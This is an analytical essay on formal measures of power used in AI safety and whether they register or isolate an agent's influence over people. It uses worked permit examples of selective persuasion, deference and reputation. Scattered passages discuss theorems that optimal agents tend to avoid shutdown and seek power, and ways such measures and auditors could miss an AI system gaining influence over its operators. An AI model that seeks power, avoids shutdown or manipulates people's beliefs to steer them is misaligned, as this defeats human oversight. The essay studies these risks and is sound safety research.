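# Formal definitions of power and whether they capture influence over other agents

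## What formal measures of power compute, and what influence over a person is

A formal measure of power takes a mathematical description of an agent and its surroundings and computes a number for how much the agent could bring about. Researchers in artificial intelligence have proposed several over the past two decades, partly to predict or restrain what AI systems do, and partly to give robots and simulated creatures a goal when nobody has set them a task. In ordinary speech, power includes influence over people as well as the ability to move things. A doctor has power over patients who follow her advice, and so does a gossip whom the whole village believes. It is unclear whether a calculation designed for an agent among objects also counts this influence, or could distinguish it from owning a warehouse.

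### The vocabulary of decisions

Most of these measures rest on a model that mathematicians call a Markov decision process. Take a woman who leaves home late for work and sees her bus standing at the stop. She is the *agent*, the one who chooses. The *state* is everything about the situation that matters for what can happen next: where she is, where the bus is, whether her bicycle has air in its tyres. Her *actions* are running for the bus and taking the bicycle. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next, and chance may enter into it. Say that running gets her to work on time with probability 0.6 and cycling with probability 0.5. ("Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action, and not on how she came to be there.)

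A *policy* is a rule that fixes what she does in every state. *Reward* is the score that expresses a goal, here 1 for arriving on time and 0 for arriving late. The *value function* gives, for each state, the total reward she can expect from there on under a given policy. Running has a value of 0.6 and cycling 0.5, so her *optimal value*, the highest she can achieve, is 0.6. With a different goal, such as getting some exercise, the reward changes and cycling becomes the better choice. In problems with many steps, modellers usually also shrink later rewards by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, as *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) does.

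Now suppose the bus driver likes her and waits when he sees her running. Her chance of arriving on time rises to 0.9, and so does her optimal value. The model represents the driver only as a transition probability. The part of a model that specifies how a person reacts to the agent's actions is its *response model*, which here is that single probability.

### Three families of measure

Attainable utility is the highest expected reward an agent could get for a given goal from its current situation. An agent is powerful under measures based on attainable utility if it could do well at many different goals. Empowerment is the maximum amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can transmit to a chosen sensor's later readings. Option value is the value of keeping outcomes available, and measures based on it depend on which outcomes the agent can still reach and how reliably it can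 reach them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, motivate the attainable-utility approach with money, which helps with almost any goal, and physical restraint, which hinders almost any. Their own measure, POWER, is an average over many goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and empowerment is meant to capture that preference for being prepared. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent that pushes a box into a corner can never again reach any arrangement with the box elsewhere.

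The families are related. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) starts from the whole set of futures that an agent could produce and treats POWER and empowerment as different ways of summarizing that set as one number. On his account, if one situation offers every future that another offers and more, all such measures rank the two situations in the same order. They can disagree only where neither set contains the other, as with a person who is wealthy but housebound and a person who is poor but mobile. Krakovna and colleagues likewise point out that, under certain conditions, attainable utility becomes a measure of reachability if each goal is to reach one particular state.

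These measures summarize the same set of futures, which limits how well they can capture influence over people. If the model leaves out how a person would respond, the set lacks the futures that depend on that response, and switching to another measure will not add them.

### Why anyone wants a number

Turner and colleagues wrote their definition to clear up a dispute. Several researchers had proposed that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals were, and critics had replied that this projects human drives onto machines. Neither side could prove its case without a definition of power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains why the dispute matters. If power helps with most final goals, an agent whose goals nobody knows will probably pursue it, and developers may find it hard to be confident before deployment that training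 has removed the tendency. He adds that a system with superhuman abilities that valued power could be catastrophic. He counts resources and information among the things that increase an agent's power. He concludes that the claim about power-seeking holds at least an element of truth, though one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

The second use is in engineering. Designers can discourage an AI system from seeking power or disturbing its surroundings by subtracting a penalty from its reward, which requires a measure of what they want to discourage. Impact measures, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes them, penalise deviation from a baseline. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead give the AI system the task of increasing a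 measure of human power, which they base on the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. In both designs the measure is a proxy, and a system that optimises for it has no incentive to preserve anything the measure omits.

A formal measure of power could easily leave out influence through talk. Oberman describes a long tradition in AI safety, known as boxing, whose proponents hope to make a system safe by letting it only answer questions. The system can't act for itself, but a person reads its answers and acts on them. Oberman's example is an assistant that gives driving directions. Because it is usually right, its user stops checking, and a year later the user follows the route turn by turn and could not reconstruct it alone. The assistant determines the route of every journey, even though a list of what it owns would be empty.

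### Power to and power over

Political theorists faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* describes a disagreement over the basic definition of power. Some theorists define it as getting someone else to do what you want (*power over*), while others define it more broadly as an ability or capacity to act (*power to*).

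The standard definition of power over someone comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957). A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise have done. A policeman who waves traffic into a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right, as they were already doing, does not. Dahl measures this power as a difference between two probabilities. B's response must come after A's act, and there must be some connection between the two, but A need not intend the result. If a father's requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming, the father has a kind of power over him, though a negative one. Dahl applies the definition only to people, and he uses "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably.

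The formal measures described above are all measures of "power to". Turner and colleagues write of power "over the environment", but the environment in their model is whatever the agent's actions can change, including other people. Early formal work on politics had already divided in a similar way. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared several definitions, including James March's, which is based on the ability to restrict outcomes, and Dahl's, which is based on getting a person to act.

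Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that the two are aspects of a single concept, because "power to" also refers to social relations. The woman at the bus stop, for example, gets to work because she can get the driver to wait. A good enough measure of "power to" might therefore also capture "power over".

Whether it does depends heavily on how the modeller writes the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates this with the Council of the early European Economic Community. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed twelve votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote on such a proposal could never matter, because the other five countries' votes in favour always added up to an even number, and Luxembourg could change the result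 only if they added up to eleven (this arithmetic is not in the entry).

But a Luxembourg minister whose judgement the German delegation trusted could have swayed Germany's four votes. The game as the entry defines it cannot represent this, because its players choose without influencing one another. The level of detail used to describe outcomes also matters, and the entry stresses that no level is right in advance. If the model records only whether the act passed, it misses any change in Germany's vote that doesn't alter the result. To capture that change, the modeller must also record who voted which way.

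### Holding influence and exercising it

A person can have influence and never use it. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) follows the philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that having power over someone requires only the ability to control what they do, even if no one uses it. Dahl distinguishes the *base* of power from the means of exploiting it. The base of a president's power over a senator includes his patronage, his veto and his charm, which are inert until he exploits them by some means, such as a promise or a threat.

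Formal measures capture the power an agent holds, whether or not it uses it. Salge and colleagues state that empowerment concerns an agent's ability to change its future, not whether it is doing so. Optimal value is likewise what the agent *could* get by following its best policy. An assistant that has never misled anyone can therefore still score high, and its clean history is no evidence that the score is wrong. Nor does a high score imply wrongdoing. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides a great deal for the players, with their consent and for their good, without disempowering them.

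### Three ways to move a person

Payments and threats influence people, but they usually draw on things the agent controls, such as money or, in one of Dahl's examples, a teacher's right to fail a student. Cases in which the agent controls only its own conduct are harder for a measure to capture. Three of these cases should be treated separately, and the late commuter can illustrate each.

*Informational influence* changes what a person does by changing what they believe. For example, a commuter takes her bicycle because a colleague texts her that the bus has broken down. The mechanism is the same whether the text is true or false.

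*Social influence* works through deference or relationship. For example, her older sister tells her to take the bicycle, and she does, without asking why or believing anything new about the bus.

*Reputational influence* works through a person's record of the agent's past conduct. Suppose two neighbours with identical cars offer a woman a lift. She goes with the one who has never been late, because the other has left her waiting twice this month.

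We can tell these influences apart by what would end them. Checking the timetable app would end the influence of the colleague's text but not the sister's. A quarrel would end hers. The reliable neighbour would lose his influence only by failing to turn up, and the other neighbour would need months of punctuality to gain it.

Real cases mix these kinds of influence. The user of Oberman's driving assistant came to rely on it because of its record, and now defers to it. If he instead inferred from a recommended turn that there must be traffic ahead, and chose a third route himself, that would be informational influence. Oberman's model includes deference but not this kind of inference or changes in what the person wants. Bales, citing the social theorist Steven Lukes, counts shaping people's preferences and beliefs to suit one's own interests as one way of exercising power.

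### Registering and isolating

To ask whether a formal measure "captures" influence over other agents is to ask two things at once, and they can have different answers.

A measure *registers* influence if its value changes when the agent's influence over a person changes. The measure does so in the commuter's case, where the driver's goodwill raised her optimal value from 0.6 to 0.9.

The measure would *isolate* influence if it separated influence over people from control of things, but here it does not. If the council had moved the bus stop closer to her door, that could also have raised her chance to 0.9, so nobody could tell from the 0.9 alone whether she had a friend or a shorter run.

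Salge and colleagues present this indifference as a strength. They want a measure that applies to any agent in any world, and they repeat the claim from the original work on empowerment that the formalism treats money in a bank account, social status in a group of chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium in the same way. If this claim is right, empowerment does register the chimpanzee's status, but the result is a number of bits that doesn't show whether it reflects status or sugar.

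The choice between the two properties depends on what the measure is for. A designer who wants to penalize an AI system for every gain in power may need only a measure that includes influence along with other kinds of power. An auditor who wants to know whether a chat assistant has gained influence over its users needs a measure that separates influence from the rest, because the total could also rise if somebody gave the assistant a better search tool.

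## Three small cases for testing a measure

An official decides whether a project goes ahead by granting or refusing a permit. If the agent does nothing, she refuses. The agent has no money to offer her and cannot sign the permit itself, so it can affect the outcome only through her decision. Let *p* be the highest probability of a grant that the agent can bring about.

The setting has only one official and one decision so that *p* is the only thing to compare. Dahl could get ten students to a Friday afternoon examination almost without fail, while the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought it pointless to ask which of them had more power, because nobody has a valid way to combine the kind of response, the number of people and the change in probability into one scale. If the first two are the same, the higher chance means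 more power.

### Persuading with a selective report

In the informational case, the project has a 0.3 chance of being sound, and both sides know this. The official wants to grant sound projects and refuse unsound ones, and she considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she grants whenever she thinks the project is at least 50% likely to be sound. This case relabels an example from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor tries to get a judge to convict. *Bayesian Persuasion* doesn't let the persuader pay the other person or change what she stands to gain, so the persuader can influence her only through information.

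If the agent says nothing, the official's belief stays at 0.3 and she refuses. If it investigates and reports everything it finds, she grants exactly the sound projects, so the chance of a grant is 0.3.

The agent can do better by choosing what to recommend. Picture a hundred such projects, 30 sound and 70 unsound. The agent recommends all 30 sound ones, since holding any back would only lose a grant. It also recommends some unsound ones, and each of these makes its recommendations a little less credible. With *x* unsound projects in the pile, a recommended project is sound with chance 30/(30 + *x*). The official goes on granting as long as this is at least one half, so *x* can rise to 30. The agent therefore recommends each unsound project with chance 30/70, or 3/7, and 60 projects in a hundred get through. That makes *p* 0.6. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the persuader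 prefers when she is exactly torn. If she needed slightly more than one half, *p* would come out just under 0.6.)

No other rule makes the official grant more often. Evidence that sometimes raises a rational person's belief must at other times lower it, so the official's beliefs after hearing the agent must average the 0.3 she started with. Suppose she grants with chance *g*. Her belief is at least 0.5 each time she does, so the average is at least 0.5 × *g*. That average is 0.3, so *g* cannot exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the averaging condition *Bayes plausibility* and prove that rationality puts no other limit on what a persuader can make someone believe.

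The official knows the rule and why the agent chose it, so she has not been tricked, but she gains nothing by listening. If she refused every project, she would be right on 70 out of 100. If she follows the recommendations, she is right on the 40 projects the agent leaves out and on 30 of the 60 it recommends, which is also 70 (this arithmetic is not in the paper).

The result depends on the agent announcing its rule beforehand and having to stick to it. Otherwise, an agent that wants a grant either way would recommend every project, the official would learn nothing, and *p* would be 0. Frechette (2017) sorts the standard models of communication by whether the listener can verify the message and whether the speaker is committed to a rule. The case just described, with unverifiable messages and no commitment, is "cheap talk". In "disclosure", the agent can prove that a sound project is sound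 or keep quiet, but it cannot forge a proof. The official then treats silence as a bad sign, and *p* is 0.3. So the same official and project give 0, 0.3 or 0.6, depending on whether the agent can prove its claims or commit to a rule (the first two values follow from the models but do not appear in Frechette's slides).

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other way of communicating gains the persuader more than theirs, so 0.6 is the maximum. Reaching it requires full commitment, which Kamenica (2019) argues is the closer match to the institution under study in most applications. The 2011 paper's examples include drug trials, whose sponsors must register the design before they collect any data, and schools that settle on a coarse grading policy.

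The agent also has to know how sceptical the official is to begin with. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies what an inexperienced prosecutor can still achieve in the same courtroom when the judge knows the prior probability of guilt but the prosecutor does not. A small change to the project example shows the danger. Suppose only 20% of projects are sound, but the agent believes that 30% are and recommends unsound ones with probability 3/7. A recommended project is then sound with probability 0.37, so the official refuses them all. The agent would have won a grant 20% of the time by telling the truth. This arithmetic is again not the paper's.

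### An official who obeys

In the social case, the agent asks for approval and the official grants it with probability 0.9. The request doesn't change her belief that the project is 30% likely to be sound. She would refuse it on its merits, but the agent is, for example, an old mentor, and she is used to doing what her mentor wants. Out of a hundred projects, she approves 90 on average, of which 27 are sound.

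Anyone who knows what the official believes and wants can derive the 0.6, but the modeller has to assume the 0.9, as with the bus driver's goodwill. Real deference may well have reasons, and a richer model would include them.

Dahl, too, stipulates his numbers, and one of his examples shows why the means matter. He supposes that a student named Jones has a one in a hundred chance of reading *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl doesn't change that chance, but a threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in a hundred. Dahl therefore has power over Jones's reading only through the threat. In the social case, a polite request does work on the official.

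### A promise kept

The reputational case takes two days. The agent has promised to send the official some figures, unrelated to the project, by this evening. If they arrive, she will hand the agent the decision tomorrow, and it can grant the project with certainty (*p* = 1). If they don't, she will refuse the project (*p* = 0). The agent can still bring about a grant while the promise is open, so its *p* is 1 until it breaks the promise and 0 afterward.

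Economists found it hard to explain why sensible people should care about past conduct in this way. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) starts from a puzzle by the game theorist Reinhard Selten. A chain store faces a series of potential rivals, one at a time. Fighting a newcomer with price cuts costs the store more than giving way, but it seems worth doing early on to deter the rest. Yet when the last rival comes, there is nobody left to deter, so the store will give way, and the last rival will enter whatever happened before. Fighting the second-to-last rival therefore achieves nothing either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier rival, back to the first, which implies that a reputation for toughness is worthless.

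Kreps and Wilson make deterrence possible by assuming that the rivals see some chance that the store enjoys a fight. In their worked example the chance is one in ten, and a rival gains 1/2 by entering unopposed and loses 1/2 if the store fights. A rival stays out if its belief that the store is the fighting kind exceeds (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of rivals still to come, counting itself. With four to come the threshold is 1/16, which is below one in ten, and with three it is 1/8, which is above. If there were a hundred rivals, the first 97 would therefore stay out, though the paper does not work through that case.

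A store that hates fighting would still fight any early rival that entered. The other rivals would learn nothing from the fight, because either kind of store would have fought. But if the store gave way even once, every later rival would conclude that it was weak. The agent's promise can work the same way, since the official may learn little when the figures arrive but a lot when they don't.

The result also holds outside the chain-store game. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider one long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and has seen all the earlier play. Suppose the opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to publicly. If that player cares enough about the future, it can then do almost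 as well as if it had made the commitment.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains the proof by counting surprises. Each time the player behaves well when observers doubted it would, their belief that it always behaves well grows by at least a fixed factor. That belief cannot exceed 1, so the number of surprises is limited. Suppose officials initially see a 1% chance that the agent always keeps its word, and a surprise is a kept promise that they had thought less than 50% likely to be kept. Each surprise at least doubles their belief, so there can be at most six (this arithmetic is not in the lecture), after which they expect the agent to keep its promises.

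A reputation can thus replace the binding announcement in the informational case, and Kamenica and Gentzkow list it as an informal source of commitment. In practice, an adviser with a good reputation may use both kinds of influence at once.

The official's all-or-nothing response is cruder than the responses in these models. In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (2023), trust grows with the length of a clean record, but each further stretch of good conduct adds less. The model closest to promise-keeping is in *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), where a patient player announces what it will do and then either always keeps its word or keeps it only when doing so benefits it. The player can secure a high payoff by building a reputation for honesty if the others are unsure which actions are available to it at the time, but its payoff may be low if they know.

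A more serious difference is that Levine and Fudenberg's opponents each play once, while the official will go on dealing with the agent. Wolitzky points out that a long-lived opponent may suspect the other side of behaving well only until she lowers her guard, in which case good behaviour may never win her over. Her suspicion would be reasonable. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, describes when an agent gains by building trust through reliable conduct and when it gains by exploiting that trust, as the agent here does if it takes over the decision and grants an unsound project. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, goes further and shows that trust can still be worth winning even if every kind of player would gain from betraying those who trust it. These models make it plausible that a kept promise could sway a reasonable official, but the case assumes that a single one is enough,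 which the models do not show.

### The lever

In the control for all three cases, a machine replaces the official. When the agent pulls a lever, the machine stamps the permit with probability *p*. If the agent leaves the lever alone, nothing happens. The control matches the social case when *p* is 0.9. For the reputational case, the agent has to wind up the machine today or it will not work tomorrow.

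In the informational case, the machine stamps every sound project and three of every seven unsound ones. A machine that stamped 60% of projects at random would stamp fewer sound ones than the official does, and a measure might give the two different values for that reason alone.

| Case | What the agent does | Why a grant follows | *p* | Matching lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Announces a binding rule and reports by it | The official's belief reaches 0.5 | 0.6 | Stamps all sound projects and 3/7 of unsound ones |
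| Social | Asks | The official defers | 0.9 | Stamps nine projects in ten |
| Reputational | Keeps a promise today | The official hands over the decision tomorrow | 1 | Works tomorrow if wound up today |

### Yardsticks from social science

Dahl's measure is the difference that A's act makes to the probability of B's response. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president and 0.1 without one, the appeal has a power of 0.3. The official never grants unless the agent acts, so the second probability is always 0 and Dahl's measure equals *p*, which gives 0.6, 0.9 and 1.

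The same subtraction would give the same values for the levers if Dahl did not restrict it to people. His measure therefore isolates influence only because someone has already separated the people from the machines.

It also depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is easy to stipulate but hard to observe. In *Some questions about the concept of power*, Nagel (1968) objects that Dahl's conditions, a positive act and a demonstrable connection, exclude influence through manipulated information and anticipated reactions. If the official knows her mentor's wishes so well that she grants nine projects in ten before anyone asks, a request changes nothing and the subtraction gives 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, although the mentor's influence over her is as strong as ever. The three cases avoid this difficulty by having her refuse by default, so a measure that passes them could still miss influence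 through anticipated reactions.

A change in probability also leaves out two costs that Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining*, argues an adequate measure must include. One is what A gives up to acquire or use the power. In the reputational case, an agent that already has the figures on file and an agent that must drop a week's work to compile them both have a *p* of 1, but the second gives up far more. The other is what B would lose by not complying, which Harsanyi calls the *strength* of A's power.

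In the informational case, the strength of the agent's power can fall as its chance of a grant rises, even though strength seems well suited to telling the official from the lever, since a lever loses nothing by failing to work. The official scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow. When the agent reports truthfully, a favourable report makes her certain that the project is sound, so she would lose the full 1 by refusing. When the agent uses its best selective rule, a recommendation leaves her belief at exactly 0.5, so she would lose nothing by refusing. The selective rule doubles the agent's chance of a grant, from 0.3 to 0.6, but reduces the strength of its power from 1 to 0 (neither paper makes this calculation). An auditor who looked only at strength would overlook the agent when it is most persuasive.

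### Passing and failing

We can test whether a measure registers influence by replacing the official with one who ignores the agent's reports, requests and promises. This lowers *p* to 0 and changes nothing else. If the model includes the official's reactions and the measure still gives the same value, the measure has failed the test.

A measure might pass this test and still be coarse, so smaller changes are worth trying too. If the official in the informational case wanted to be 75% sure before granting, the averaging argument would limit *p* to 0.3/0.75, or 0.4. A measure that changes when *p* drops from 0.6 to 0 but not when it drops from 0.6 to 0.4 can show that the agent has influence but not how much. The measure's values need not equal *p* or share its scale, but they must rise and fall with it.

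One can test whether a measure isolates influence by replacing the official with the matching lever and keeping *p* the same. A measure that gives both the same value fails, however well it registers influence. If the values differ, it may be because someone specified which variable is the official's decision, as Dahl's definition requires. That can be good enough for an auditor who already knows which parts of the system are people, but it means the formula alone does not distinguish people from levers.

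The difference might also come entirely from the level of detail, since a model of a person usually contains more detail than a model of a lever. We can check this by comparing the official who ignores the agent with a lever that has come loose from its machine. The agent can get nothing out of either, so a measure of influence over people should give both the same value.

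## Testing attainable utility: how well the agent could do across many goals

An official who ignores the agent leaves it with a refusal, whether its goal is to get the project built, to stop it or something else. With an official who listens, it could do better at some of these goals. POWER captures the difference by averaging over goals. For an agent in state *s* with discount factor γ (gamma), Turner and colleagues define it as:

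POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R* is a goal, written as a reward for every state, and *V*<sub>*R*</sub> is the optimal value for that goal. E is the average over a distribution of goals that the modeller must choose. The optimal value includes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer change, so the formula subtracts *R*(*s*) to leave only future rewards.

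The factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, keeps POWER between 0 and 1 when every reward lies between 0 and 1. An agent that received a reward of 1 at every future step would collect γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). This sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but multiplying it by the factor always gives 1.

The formula simplifies if the agent acts once and the outcome then lasts forever. The same reward repeats at every step, so γ cancels, and POWER is the average over goals of the best expected reward that any action offers. Turner and colleagues give two values for rewards that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. POWER is 1/2 for an agent stuck with a single outcome, which is the average of one reward, and 2/3 for an agent that can choose freely between two outcomes, which is the average of the larger of two rewards.

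### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues prove theorems that compare situations by the futures they offer. Suppose situation A offers a copy of every future that situation B offers, where a copy may have some state labels swapped. Then, for any distribution of goals, at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards among the states give A more POWER as give B more. If the environment meets some further conditions, at least as many reshufflings also make an optimal agent more likely to go to A as make it more likely to go to B.

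The main application is to shutdown. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so for most goals a patient optimal agent avoids shutting down. In *Pac-Man*, most reward functions favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's score.

The definition of POWER doesn't guarantee that optimal agents will seek it. In an example from Turner and colleagues, one route has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but the second is optimal for two-thirds of goals. This is because the first route is a detour unless the agent wants the one extra outcome it offers.

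The theorems cover optimal policies in finite models where the agent sees the whole state. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems are rarely optimal and that agents in real tasks usually can't see the whole state. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli relax the optimality assumption and find similar power-seeking tendencies in many kinds of decision-maker whose behaviour can be redirected by changing a parameter, such as the objective. Turner adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake.

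None of this proves anything about power over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER disempowers other agents. Thorstad (2026) makes the same point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that an agent has more POWER when it is better placed to achieve its goals, which could be to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea. He is right that a high POWER score is not evidence of a threat. But POWER could still include influence over people, since an official's cooperation is useful even to an agent that wants to save whales.

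### Values for the permit cases

Each permit case ends in a grant or a refusal. A goal gives a reward of *g* for a grant and *r* for a refusal, both drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that does nothing gets *r*. An agent that uses its influence gets a grant with probability *p* and a refusal otherwise, so its expected reward is *r* + *p* × (*g* − *r*). It will use its influence only if its goal favours a grant.

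On average, *r* is 1/2. Half of all goals favour a grant, and among those the gap between *g* and *r* averages 1/3. Influence therefore adds *p* × 1/2 × 1/3 on average, which gives:

POWER = 0.5 + *p*/6

| What the agent can do | *p* | POWER with the official | POWER with the matching lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that works | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Report truthfully | 0.3 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| Report selectively | 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
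| Ask, as her old mentor | 0.9 | 0.650 | 0.650 |
| Decide for itself, after keeping its promise | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

Turner and colleagues do not discuss these cases, so all the values here come from applying their definition. The value in the last row matches the 2/3 they give for a free choice between two outcomes.

POWER reflects all three kinds of influence. It falls to 0.5 if the official stops listening, and it also responds to smaller changes in influence. If she had to be 75% sure before granting, selective reporting would achieve a *p* of 0.4 and the agent's POWER would be 0.567. With two outcomes, this doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. More influence can never lower POWER, whatever the goals are, because the agent is free not to use it.

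The reputational case shows that POWER can measure influence an observer might miss. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads to states with higher POWER on average. Keeping the promise leads to a POWER of 0.667 and breaking it to 0.5, so sending the official her figures on time counts as seeking POWER, although the figures have nothing to do with the project. It counts even if the agent sends them out of courtesy, because the definition doesn't depend on motives.

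### The lever scores the same

The official and the lever get identical values because the formula contains only the probabilities of outcomes and their rewards, with no term for whether a grant came from a person's decision. POWER correctly treats the loose lever like the official who ignores the agent, but it does not isolate influence over people.

An auditor could try to isolate the agent's influence over the official by computing POWER twice, once with the official as she is and once with an official who ignores the agent. For the mentor, the difference is 0.65 − 0.5, or 0.15. As with Dahl's measure, someone must first specify which part of the model represents the person.

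The subtraction also misses influence over a person when the agent can get the same outcomes without her. Suppose the agent has a key to the cabinet where the official keeps her stamp, and can grant the permit itself. Its POWER is then 0.667 whether she defers to it or ignores it, so the difference is 0, although the agent has as much influence over her as before. Similarly, an AI system that already controlled most of what it needed could gain a great deal of influence over its operators while its POWER barely changed.

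On this measure, informing the official and manipulating her also differ only in degree. Truthful reporting scores 0.55 and selective reporting scores 0.60. The official makes the right decision on every project when the reporting is truthful and on 70 out of 100 when it is selective, but the calculation does not include her interests.

Even if the list of outcomes includes whether the project was sound, an agent that can report selectively still differs only in degree from one that can only keep quiet or tell the truth. There are now four outcomes with independent rewards: a grant or a refusal, for a sound or an unsound project. Let *a* be how much more a goal rewards granting a sound project than refusing it, and let *b* be the same for an unsound one. Compared with silence, truthful reporting gains the agent 0.3*a*, and selective reporting gains it 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* (the second 0.3 is 0.7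 × 3/7). An agent that can only keep quiet or tell the truth still has a POWER of 0.55. If it can also report selectively, its POWER is 0.5 plus 0.3 times the average of the largest of 0, *a* and *a* + *b*, or 0.585.

The matching lever now scores 0.57, slightly less than the official's 0.585. The scores differ only because the agent can choose between two ways of reporting to the official, while the lever has one setting. A lever with a second setting that stamps only sound projects would also score 0.585. A machine that stamped 60% of projects at random would score 0.576, more than the matching lever, though it is even less like a person.

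### How influence drops out

POWER registers influence in these cases because the model includes everything it needs. There are three easy ways to lose it.

The modeller may leave out the response model. Suppose nobody has studied how the official reacts to reports and requests, so the modeller assumes she grants 40% of projects whatever the agent does. Every action then leads to the same mixture of outcomes, and POWER is 0.5 however persuasive the agent actually is.

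The state may leave out the official's memory. Suppose it records only the date and the status of the permit. Tomorrow morning the state is the same whether or not the figures arrived, so a Markov model must assign the same probability to the official handing over the decision in both cases. If agents keep half of their promises, a modeller who fits the model to past cases will estimate this probability as one half. POWER is then 0.583 in both cases, instead of 0.667 after a kept promise and 0.5 after a broken one. The same modeller would probably remember to record whether the machine had been wound up, because that is visible.

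Tarsney's use of decision trees instead of Markov models makes the mistake harder to commit. A decision tree splits at every choice, so the morning after a kept promise and the morning after a broken one are different points in the tree. But the modeller still has to know that the official will behave differently at each point.

The goals may also cover only physical features. Suppose each goal rewards the position of a robot, the charge in its battery and the arrangement of the boxes in the office. A grant and a refusal then always earn the same reward, so *g* − *r* is 0 and POWER stays at 0.5 for any value of *p*. POWER might still reflect influence if the permit allows a building and some goals are about buildings, but only if the model runs long enough to include the construction.

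Partial neglect is harder to notice. If the reward differs between a grant and a refusal under only one goal in a hundred, the formula becomes 0.5 + *p*/600, and the mentor's POWER is 0.5015. His influence still affects the measure, but anyone estimating POWER from a sample of goals would probably take the difference from 0.5 for noise.

### Counting outcomes

The list of outcomes can also be too long. Suppose the state records what the agent said as well as what the official decided, as in a model of a chat assistant whose states are transcripts. An agent whose requests the official ignores can now bring about two outcomes, "silent and refused" or "asked and refused", each with its own random reward. Its POWER is 0.667. If she always obeyed, its outcomes would be "silent and refused" or "asked and granted", and its POWER would still be 0.667. The mentor, whose requests work nine times in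 ten, would have a POWER of 0.659, slightly less than the agent she ignores, because he can't be sure which outcome a request will produce.

Being able to choose its own words raises the agent's score here, so the score doesn't show whether those words have any effect. A modeller can avoid this by giving the same reward to all transcripts that end in the same decision, but that requires judging which differences between transcripts matter.

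Thorstad makes a similar objection, the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the agent's single shutdown state with a network of harmless internal states, such as different ways of counting sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that optimal agents will tend to enter it. With nine such states, and the ability to remain in any of them, the agent's POWER would be 0.9, compared with 0.667 for an agent that controls the permit completely (Thorstad does not calculate this).

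Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems must either accept the result, in which case Dreamland is an easy way to keep AI systems from causing harm, or reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are much the same and value them similarly. He has some sympathy with that reply, but it abandons counting states, which the argument that agents will avoid shutdown depends on.

*MDPs are not subjective* argues, using *Pac-Man* as its example, that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model, a Markov decision process (MDP), so the modeller can't choose it freely. The essay replies to the general worry that a modeller could turn any environment into an evenly branching tree, in which every state has the same POWER, or declare that one state is really a million similar ones.

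This works well for a video game, whose program specifies the states. It also deals with the forgotten promise, because the official's memory affects what she does next and a model without it gets the dynamics wrong. But the transcript model gets the dynamics right. It predicts the official's decisions as well as the two-outcome model does, and it could accurately describe how a chat assistant works, yet it still gives an agent she ignores the same POWER as one she obeys. Whether POWER captures influence therefore depends on which outcomes the goals treat as different, as well as on whether the model is accurate.

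### Choosing the goals

Goals can also be about what people believe. Those running a campaign may want the public to think a product is safe, whatever the public then does. A measure that only includes goals about permits and buildings would leave out most of what such a campaign achieves.

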